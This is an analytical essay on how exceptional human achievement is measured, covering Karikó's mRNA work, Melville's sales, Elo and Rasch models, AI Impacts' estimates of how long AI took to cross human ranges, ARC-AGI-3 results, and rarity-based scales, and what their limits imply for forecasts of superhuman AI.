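# Measuring exceptional human achievement in science, art and social impact, and what its limits mean for AI forecasts

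## What is being measured, and what a common scale requires

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI with the best people in a field. They may want to know when an AI system will do research as well as a leading scientist, write as well as a leading novelist, or do as much good as an outstanding benefactor. Answering these questions requires measuring what those people achieve. Existing measures include contest ratings, test scores, peer review, citation counts, literary prizes, lists of solved problems and estimates of lives saved. People designed most of them for other purposes, such as pairing tournament players or allocating grants, and they tend to separate ordinary performers from good ones more easily than good ones from the best.

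The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for an AI that equals or surpasses the leading human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Both definitions assume that people and machines can be placed on a common scale, and the definition of superintelligence also assumes that distances on that scale can be compared.

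### Ability, output and outcome

Calling someone a great scientist or writer may be a claim about ability (what the person can do), output (the work itself, such as a proof or a novel) or outcome (what followed from the work, such as citations, sales or lives saved). Achievement is what a person or system has produced, judged by its quality or effects. People can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from output. They often infer the output's quality from its outcome, and an error there carries over to their estimate of ability.

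The three diverged for years in the career of the biochemist Katalin Karikó. Smithsonian magazine's *Nobel Prize in Medicine Honors Two Scientists Who Enabled mRNA Vaccines* (2023) reports that in 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman found a way to alter messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, so that it no longer set off a harmful inflammatory reaction. The journal *Nature* rejected their paper as an "incremental contribution", according to Yale Scientific (2024), and the work gained little attention when another journal published it. Funders showed little interest either, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023), and Karikó says that her university eventually forced her to retire. The modifications later made the first Covid-19 vaccines possible, as Saey, Rosen and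 Garcia de Jesús wrote in *Early mRNA research that led to COVID-19 vaccines wins 2023 medicine Nobel* (2023), when the pair received the Nobel Prize.

By 2023, the outcome of the unchanged 2005 output was different because a pandemic had created a use for the work and many other people had built on it. The work's counterfactual impact depends on how much of the benefit would have come anyway. Ability is even harder to infer from this record. Karikó remembers wondering whether she was "not good enough, not smart enough", and two people made the discovery, so it can't be used to score either of them separately.

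Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* is a comparable case from literature. The American publisher printed 2,915 copies in November 1851 and still had unsold copies three years later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Herman Melville's Great American Novel, 'Moby-Dick,' Only Got Mixed Reviews*. Many critics took the book for a simple adventure tale. Melville died in near obscurity in 1891, according to Time magazine, and the book found its large audience in the twentieth century. British and American reviewers were also judging slightly different outputs, because the London edition differed from the American one in around 600 places and lacked the epilogue.

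With AI, a forecaster has to choose among the three in advance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines its levels by ability. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Under its definition, a system that demonstrably can do the tasks has reached the level even if nobody deploys it, because legal and social obstacles unrelated to skill may delay its use. The paper also recommends tasks that resemble work people value outside the laboratory. It is hard to test for exceptional achievement with such tasks, because no examiner can set "find out how to make mRNA safe to inject" as a test item with a known answer before anyone has found out. The evidence for ability at the very top therefore consists mostly of past output.

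### Skill levels and reference populations

A few named levels usually describe the range of skill. A novice has begun to learn but has little practice. The median professional is in the middle of those who do the work for a living. The top 1 per cent are those above the 99th percentile, and the best living practitioner is a single person. The human range is the distance, on some measure, from a weak or median performer to the best one.

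These levels mean little unless the population is specified. If the population is all adults, the top 1 per cent in physics includes almost anyone with a physics degree. If it is everyone who has published a physics paper, the top 1 per cent are established researchers, though the population still includes students who published once and left. If it is tenured physicists, the top 1 per cent are the few whom most of the others have heard of. An AI system might reach the top 1 per cent of adults years before it reached the top 1 per cent of tenured physicists, and "the top 1 per cent in physics" would be an accurate description both times.

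Early reports put GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A re-analysis described in the newsletter One Useful Thing put it in the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who pass. The last two figures differ only because they use different comparison groups.

Definitions of AGI vary in the same way. Morris and colleagues place their "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who already have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for an English writing task includes only people fluent in English. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but concede that no practical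 sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities.

"Expert" is an even looser term. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the results of experiments, 74.4 per cent of the "expert-level" human group hold doctorates, 17.9 per cent master's degrees and 7.7 per cent bachelor's degrees, so a model compared with this group is being compared with fairly ordinary qualified scientists. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from results. At least two specialists try each task, and the best attempt becomes the "expert baseline", which therefore tends to rise as more specialists try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state their experts' fields and their education or experience, because outsiders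 otherwise cannot tell what a comparison with experts means.

### Types of scale

Once a forecaster has chosen a population, they still need to know what kind of number the instrument produces. The usual classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts scales by the changes one can make to all the numbers without losing information. A scale that allows more kinds of change provides less information.

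| Scale | Change that loses nothing | Example | Everyday claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | "Better than" |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Degrees Celsius | "As far above the expert as the expert is above the novice" |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length; copies sold | "Ten times better" |

Temperature illustrates the difference between the lower two rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary. Some physicists, including Norman Campbell, thought that ranking alone did not count as measurement. A forecaster can set that dispute aside and ask which claims a given set of numbers can support.

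Suppose the median professional scores 50 on some test, the best human 70 and an AI system 110. The AI leads the best human by 40 points, twice the best human's 20-point lead over the median professional, so on this task it just meets the AI Futures Project's condition for superintelligence. But if the test only ranks performance, squaring every score is equally legitimate. The scores become 2,500, 4,900 and 12,100, and the AI's lead is now three times the best human's. Taking logarithms of the original scores instead makes it about 1.3 times. The AI beats the best human in all three versions, but the relative size of its lead changes, and the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one version.

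Any scale with equal intervals needs a rule for which intervals count as equal, and even for temperature someone had to choose one. The physicist Ernst Mach observed that thermometric fluids expand at different, nonlinearly related rates, and argued that no fact settles which of them expands evenly. Chess ratings base their intervals on the expected results of games, but research and fiction have no agreed equivalent. According to Stevens, psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He did not want to ban averages on such scales, since they often lead to useful results, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Medians and percentiles avoid this problem because they depend only on order.

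Ratio claims are still common. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that on many tasks the best humans are "many times better" than mediocre ones, and adds that the people in such comparisons have mostly been good enough to enter the field. "Many times" makes sense for anything that can be counted from zero, such as copies sold. A table of Melville's lifetime sales in *Jacob’s Ladder* (2011), a page on the literary blog Biblioklept, lists 16,320 copies of the early novel *Typee* and 3,715 of *Moby-Dick*. *Typee* sold 4.4 times as many copies, but that does not make it 4.4 times as good, and few critics today would call it better. Claims that one researcher is ten times better than another usually rest on ten times as many papers or citations. That is a ratio of output or outcome, and inferring ten times the ability from it requires a separate argument.

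### People and machines on one scale

A common scale places different people, fields or kinds of mind on a single measure. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that general intelligence has such a scale. They argue that to get a single number, one would have to list the kinds of task, weight them and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because although skill at such puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people, that is no evidence that it does in machines.

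The same difficulty arises within a single profession. Researchers choose problems, design experiments, interpret data and persuade colleagues. If an AI system is better than a given scientist at some of these tasks and worse at others, which one is the better researcher depends on how the tasks are weighted, so even an ordinal claim is unsafe. This matters much less when one side is better at every task, because any positive weights then give the same order. The AI Futures Project's phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" comes close to that condition. But such a lead establishes only a ranking, and the claim that one gap is twice as large as another still requires an interval scale for each task.

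Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to build a common scale with the whole world population as the reference. They estimate the share p of all people who would succeed at a task and set the task's level at L = −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, one person in 100 can do a level 2 task and one in 1,000 a level 3 task. Each step up therefore means that success is ten times rarer, whereas equal steps on most test scores have no such definite meaning. The scale measures only how rare success is, not the quality or value of the work. Level 5, the top of their scale, corresponds to one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people alive today. The best living practitioner would be close to level 10.

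### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. As a measure of literary quality, Melville's sales are reliable but not valid. Two clerks working through the publishers' accounts would get nearly the same totals, and both would rank *Typee* far above *Moby-Dick*. We can call that ranking wrong only by relying on another judgement, here that of later critics and readers, and its validity is also open to question.

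Tests of AI systems can lack reliability or validity. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system may produce wildly different results when it repeats a task. Scores can also be consistent but misleading if the test doesn't isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure, or if its answers have leaked into the training data.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In classical test theory it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

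reliability = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of people's true levels and σ_E is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If σ_E is 5 points, a test given to a broad population with a σ_T of 15 points has a reliability of 225/250, or 0.9. In an elite group with a σ_T of only 3 points, the same test's reliability falls to 9/34, or about 0.26. This also limits validity, because under the theory's assumptions a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability, here about 0.5. Reliability falls less in fields with heavy tails, where the true levels of the best people may be far apart.

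### Near the top of the range

There are few cases near the top. In a sample of 1,000 professionals, hundreds of people help to estimate the median, but only about ten are above the 99th percentile and only one is the best. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test for AI, equalling or beating the highest human score on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Exceptional people also tend to produce few exceptional works each. Luck can't be averaged out for someone with one great discovery, the way it can for a chess player over hundreds of games.

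Competent judges are also scarce. Burnell and colleagues observe that the quality of a creative work is highly subjective, especially when its features are entirely new. Those who know enough to judge work at the frontier are often the author's friends or rivals. The novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, for example, saw "much greater power" in *Moby-Dick* than in Melville's earlier books, but he was Melville's neighbour and friend, and the book is dedicated to him.

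Recognition can also come long after the work. Karikó and Weissman received their Nobel Prize 18 years after their discovery. According to Smithsonian magazine's *During Melville's Lifetime, Fame Proved Elusive for a Literary Giant*, Melville's reputation began to revive only in the 1920s, about seventy years after *Moby-Dick* appeared. A forecaster whose question closes in 2030 has to settle it using the judgements available by then.

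## Ratings from contests and scores from tests

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, usually within hours, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. With enough results, a statistician can build an interval scale of skill without anyone judging the moves. Much the same method works for tests with known answers. The clearest cases of AI overtaking the best humans come from scales of this kind.

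### Elo ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives every player a number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has, per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, usually between 10 and 40. With K at 20, a player at 1500 who beats one at 1900 gains 18 points, while beating an equal would have earned only 10. Ratings settle down when the predictions match the results.

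AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, the average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the record, 2882, in 2014. A beginner rated 800 is 2,000 points below a champion rated 2800. Since 2,000/400 is 5, the beginner's expected score against the champion is 1/(1 + 10^5), or about one point in 100,000 games.

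The rating formula gives a player rated 2800 odds of 100,000 to one against a beginner rated 800, but nobody has observed those odds directly. Playing 100,000 games at ten a day would take 27 years, and the beginner would improve in that time. The figure comes from a chain of shorter comparisons. Players rated 1200 beat those rated 800 at odds of ten to one, players rated 1600 beat those rated 1200 at the same odds, and so on through five links. People do play the games within each link, but the formula assumes that the odds multiply along the chain.

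Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a champion at 2800 isn't 3.5 times as good as a beginner at 800. Differences between ratings are meaningful, because a 400-point gap represents the same odds anywhere on the scale, but those odds depend on the rules of the contest. Suppose there were no draws and ratings were based on best-of-three matches instead of single games. A player who wins ten games out of eleven, which corresponds to a 400-point gap, would win about 97.7 per cent of matches. Those are odds of 42 to one, so the gap would grow to about 650 points even though neither player's skill had changed. A human range of 2,000 points in chess therefore can't be compared with a range of points in another game, still less with a range of ability in physics.

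### Test items as opponents

Item response theory, the standard method behind large educational tests, treats each question as an opponent. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ who meets an item of difficulty b has

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the Elo curve in different units, with one unit of θ worth about 174 Elo points. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly half the time. A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by a second number for each item, its discrimination, because some items separate strong from weak candidates more sharply than others. As Romero and colleagues point out, difficulty in this sense has to be estimated from many people's answers. With those estimates, people who answered different items can be compared on one scale, just as Elo ratings allow comparisons between chess players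 who have never played each other.

The method loses precision when the questions are much too easy for the person. On a test of 50 equally difficult items, the standard error is 0.28 units, or about 50 Elo points, for someone whose ability matches the items. For someone four units above them, it is 1.06 units, or about 185 points. That person has a 40 per cent chance of a perfect score, which sets only a lower bound on ability. Someone six units above the items has an 88 per cent chance of a perfect score. This second person's odds of answering any given item correctly are about seven times the first's, yet the test will often give both of them 50 out of 50.

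Harder items would separate the top scorers, but someone has to write them and know the answers, and enough people must be able to solve them to show how hard they are. Chess avoids this problem because strong players provide the difficulty for each other. The nearest equivalent for research or fiction would be to have experts choose the better of two works. The same formula would apply, but the ratings would depend on how well the experts judge.

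### How long AI took to cross the human range

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to beyond the best humans at several tasks. The table gives five of these estimates, and its last row adds a test from 2026.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | About 49 |
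| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the champion | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: bots can beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012: fewer errors than the median of five people | 2015: fewer errors than one trained annotator | 3 |
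| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026: leading models score below 1 per cent | September 2026: fewer actions than the median player on most levels | About half |

The start and end points are of very different kinds, even though the durations look comparable. Chess has the best data, but even its starting point comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec for which AI Impacts could find no source. AI Impacts sets the end point at 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and the best human rating was 2851. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match is weaker evidence than having the higher rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same association's lists and puts programs above human level by 2005. Both dates assume that the Swedish list and the human lists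 share a scale, which requires enough games connecting the two pools of players.

The Swedish list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, already above the average player's 1500. By these figures, programs took at least 22 of the 49 years to get from the level of the average player to that of the best, which matters to the dispute over how wide the human range is.

Chess ratings can also be used to check the AI Futures Project's condition for superintelligence, which is a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. By July 2020 the best engine had reached 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. To meet the condition, an engine would need a rating of 4246 if the median professional is at 2200, which puts the best human 682 points ahead, or 3646 if the median professional is at 2500. The engines of 2020 fell short of both figures,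 although Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score only about two points in 100 games against the best of them.

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 9 dan for the strongest professionals. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so counting ranks would misstate how much of the human range a program had covered. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, but three games are weak evidence that it was better overall. Grace adds that a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11 per cent of games, the October version should beat him more than half the time. This inference multiplies the odds from the two pairings, as Elo ratings do.

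The draughts program Chinook took the world title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of cancer after six draws. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* concludes only that Chinook was close to the best player, and it warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, so a program that plays perfectly cannot do better than draw against a perfect opponent, though it could still get better at beating weak ones.

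The end point for StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, is lower. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, sets it at the 5–0 victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agrees. Whether AlphaStar reached a high professional level depends on whether fast and accurate clicking counts as part of the skill.

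ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has the weakest human reference points, because photo labelling has no champions. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, made up of its researchers and a few friends, did the task. Their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 per cent, and their median of 81 per cent became the beginner level. The upper level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. That annotator labelled 1,500 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. By these measures, AI took three years to get from the beginner level to the upper level. The program counted as crossing the upper level in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5 per cent, so its lead was about the size of the uncertainty in the human figure.

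### Why a follow-up stopped measuring durations

AI Impacts had also invited others to find out how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and from there to superhuman skill. Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure these times in five areas: poker, image classification, summarizing text, static visual art and handling objects. Partway through, Ellis switched to describing how people and programs differ at each task, mostly for practical reasons. Developers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no data on when those programs passed beginners or average players. In other tasks, people and programs differed more in kind than in degree.

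Poker shows the first problem. Michael Caro's program ORAC reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private in 1983 and then mostly lost to champions in 1984, but nobody officially documented its performance. In 1997 the University of Alberta program Loki played "better than average" at limit Texas hold 'em, one form of poker, and in 2015 its successor Cepheus became unbeatable at that form. By these dates, crossing the upper part of the range took 18 years. Crossing the lower part took at least 14 years, but that figure is measured from a first attempt and not from any human level.

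In summarization, the task changed. Early programs copied out the most important sentences of a document, and later ones wrote new sentences. Ellis's figure of 14 years from beginner to average runs from a 2005 program that copied sentences to a 2019 program that wrote new ones, so it has no clear meaning.

In image classification, people and programs made different kinds of mistakes. People made mistakes over breeds of dog and categories they didn't know existed, while programs failed when an image required context or abstract understanding. Similar error rates can hide such differences. Ellis still gives durations for ImageNet, but they conflict with those of AI Impacts, only because the two classify the same annotator differently. AI Impacts uses that annotator's 5.1 per cent error rate for trained performance, the end of its range. Ellis's table lists the same rate as "average" human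 performance, and superhuman performance begins there only in 2017, at half that error rate.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Recent crossings have been much faster. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review several and find that AI repeatedly went from well below an expert baseline to at or above it in one to two years. They put most trust in results certified by outsiders, such as the gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 that a Google DeepMind system achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year before, an earlier pair of systems had scored 28 with more human help. These intervals start closer to the expert level than AI Impacts' do, which explains part of the contrast with chess.

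ARC-AGI-3 is faster still and unusually well documented. It consists of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of coloured cells, tries actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Under the scoring system in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that finishes a level earns

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

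When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and, by July, 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a second setup that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100 per cent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported in November.

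Some of this suddenness comes from the squaring. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8 per cent, and so would a model that played a few games well and failed at the rest. Equal gains in score therefore don't represent equal gains in skill. But the progress was real, and it surprised the people who built the test, who had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

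The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is modest. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco and played each game once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. The foundation later changed it to the median of those who completed the level, because one lucky run could set the earlier standard. Under that earlier standard, the same AI scores would have indicated performance closer to the top of a small group.

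When the foundation says "Humans can solve 100 per cent" of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42 per cent) solved the whole game. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90 per cent. That can't be right for the public games, even though they are the easier ones, because most attempts were unfinished, and missing only the last level of even the longest game caps the score at about 82 per cent.

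Astra has therefore overtaken the typical successful player among ordinary members of the public. How it would compare with the best puzzle solvers is unknown, because the foundation did not look for them. A forum commenter, momom2, objects that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. This is nearly true of the headline score, because credit for a level stops slightly above the baseline and no game can count for more than 100 per cent. The underlying action counts don't have that limit, which is how ARC Prize could report the 51.7 per cent figure.

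The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests so densely that models could do well with less reasoning. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the tests' numbering of colours, which wasn't in the prompt. To make the new games harder to train on, it keeps 110 of the 135 private. The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it does not show AGI, because the games, unlike most problems in the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

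### Difficulty as rarity in the world population

Each of these tests has its own human reference group, so scores on different tests can't be compared. Romero and colleagues try to make them comparable with the rarity scale from the previous section, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who would succeed. The scale is hard to apply in practice because nobody has tested a sample of the world's population, and the right value of B may differ from one ability to another.

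The human results come from five sources. Two are international school surveys, PISA (15-year-olds) and TIMSS (roughly ages 9 to 14). The third, ICAR, is a set of public reasoning tests whose data come mainly from young volunteers. In UK Biobank, 168,415 middle-aged and older British adults had two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. ReliabilityBench adds 401 questions and 189 respondents from Britain and the United States. The team dropped questions that depended on pictures.

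The team asked language models to extrapolate from these samples to the world population. A typical prompt describes the PISA survey, gives a question about walking speed that 19 per cent of the students got right, and asks what percentage of all living people would get it right, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness. The team could not check the answers directly, because no true figure exists, so it tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. It gave the models the success rate in one subgroup, such as older participants or one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample.

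| Data | Average error with a language model | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

The last column shows the results of using the subgroup's rate for the whole sample without adjustment. On ICAR, the models cut the error by roughly a third to a half. On TIMSS, two of the five models did slightly better than no adjustment and three did worse. The models' TIMSS estimates also had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true order of difficulty, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The results differed by culture, with a correlation of about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Korea, Finland and Egypt. Romero and colleagues interpret this as the method getting predictably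 worse with cultural distance, and they expect better models to close the gap. The failure in the second group is serious for a scale meant to cover the whole world, and the step from a school survey to all of humanity is much larger than any they could check.

The team estimated the bases separately, using ADeLe, an existing framework with written descriptions of demand levels from 0 to 5 for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. A language model assigned each question its levels. If the descriptions were evenly spaced, each step up would make success ten times rarer. For each ability, the team took the questions that mainly demanded it, averaged their estimated difficulty at each level, and fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line's slope is m, the base is B = 10^m.

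| Ability | Base B | Fit (R²) | Level 5 is about one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 0.65 | 33.5 million |
| Attention | 17.2 | 0.86 | 1.5 million |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | 3,450 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 | 3 |

The last column follows from p = B^−5. Level 5 in knowledge would include about 2.3 million of the 8 billion people alive, while level 5 in volume would include about 240. Before calibration, both had the same label. This is good evidence that a level 5 system on one of these scales may be nothing like a level 5 system on another. It is the paper's most useful result for anyone comparing profiles of AI abilities.

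The figures at the top, though, are close to worthless as estimates of rarity. Raising 10^m to the fifth power magnifies any error in the slope, m. If the line for volume was fitted to five averages, an R² of 0.65 implies a standard error of about 0.64 in a slope of 1.5. An error of that size changes "one in 33.5 million" by a factor of about 1,500 in either direction. For knowledge, the factor is about 13. These factors don't include the error in the language models' guesses about the world population.

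### Can ordinary samples say anything about exceptional people?

School questions are too easy to measure exceptional achievement, whatever the statistics. The whole UK Biobank sample would be expected to contain 0.005 people at the level of one in 33.5 million. Guessing further limits multiple-choice questions, because someone who knows nothing will pick the right one of four answers a quarter of the time, which is level 0.6 with B = 10. No set of these questions can show directly that only one person in a million could do something, so the upper levels have to come from extending a line beyond the data.

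Romero and colleagues concede that they have few sources, and note that detailed public data of this kind are rare. Their main reply is that the human data only set the units. They argue that the choice of unit matters little for the metre or the degree Celsius, and that once the scale exists, one can place any group on it, including highly educated people. They compare the method to taking the average human foot as a unit and then measuring other objects with it.

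The comparison holds only for the middle of the scale. A one-metre rod can measure a long wall if it is laid down repeatedly, but rarity can't be extended that way because it can't go beyond one person in 8 billion. Beyond the tested range, the levels depend on the written descriptions being properly spaced, and the fitted bases show that they aren't. Placing leading scientists on the scale would also require tasks that only they can do, and none of the five sources contains any.

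Google DeepMind's framework uses a narrower and better-educated reference group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because they want to cover a wide range of people but also test knowledge and abilities that usually develop only in adulthood and through schooling. People and AI systems would do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition.

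A sample like this will almost never include exceptional people. Someone whose ability is one in 100,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. The researchers would need to test about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A system above the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would have beaten nearly all the people tested, but they would probably not include a leading mathematician or novelist.

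Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile at the 99th percentile, and they ask for some tasks that test the limits of human capability. Their framework is mainly a way to find weaknesses. They expect a system with a serious gap in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and an ordinary sample of people is the right comparison for finding such gaps. A low score on a faculty can therefore count against a claim that an AI matches the best humans in a field that depends on that faculty, but a high score does little to support the claim because, as they acknowledge, the link between these faculties and real-world work still needs empirical study. They also leave creativity out of the ten and recommend testing systems separately on the work people intend to give them.

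## How far the best are from the median

Chess programs took at least 22 years to get from the level of the average player to that of the best. Whether to expect a similar delay in research or writing depends partly on how far the best people in those fields are from the median. Some forecasting models use this distance as an input. Estimates of it range from a few per cent to a factor of a hundred or more, largely because people measure different things.

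### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot to Einstein. In his own, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, with the two humans side by side.

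Yudkowsky justifies the second drawing by comparing the design of brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may owe his advantage to minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design from either of theirs. Yudkowsky adds that human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over meat, so even Einstein's was poorly suited to physics. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

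AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide, based on people's performance. On most tasks, people range from completely unable to world champion. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies are nearly identical in design. AI also took decades to cross the human range in several board games.

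These two positions are compatible, since a small difference in design can produce a large difference in performance, as it does in runners. They conflict only if similarity of design means that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross it, but he still puts the time at less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history.

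AI Impacts also warns that human variation is very weak evidence of how hard AI progress will be. Each generation inherits new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. If some of them affect the brain, people will differ noticeably in ability no matter how hard it is to improve on a good brain, so a wide human range is weak evidence that AI will take long to cross it. The similarity of human brains is also weak evidence that AI will cross the range quickly. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but an AI that matched only the brain-dead person would still be far from matching the healthy one.

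### Why small advantages multiply

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley counted the publications of research staff and reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak. The publication rates were roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms followed a bell curve, so most researchers published little while a few published a great deal.

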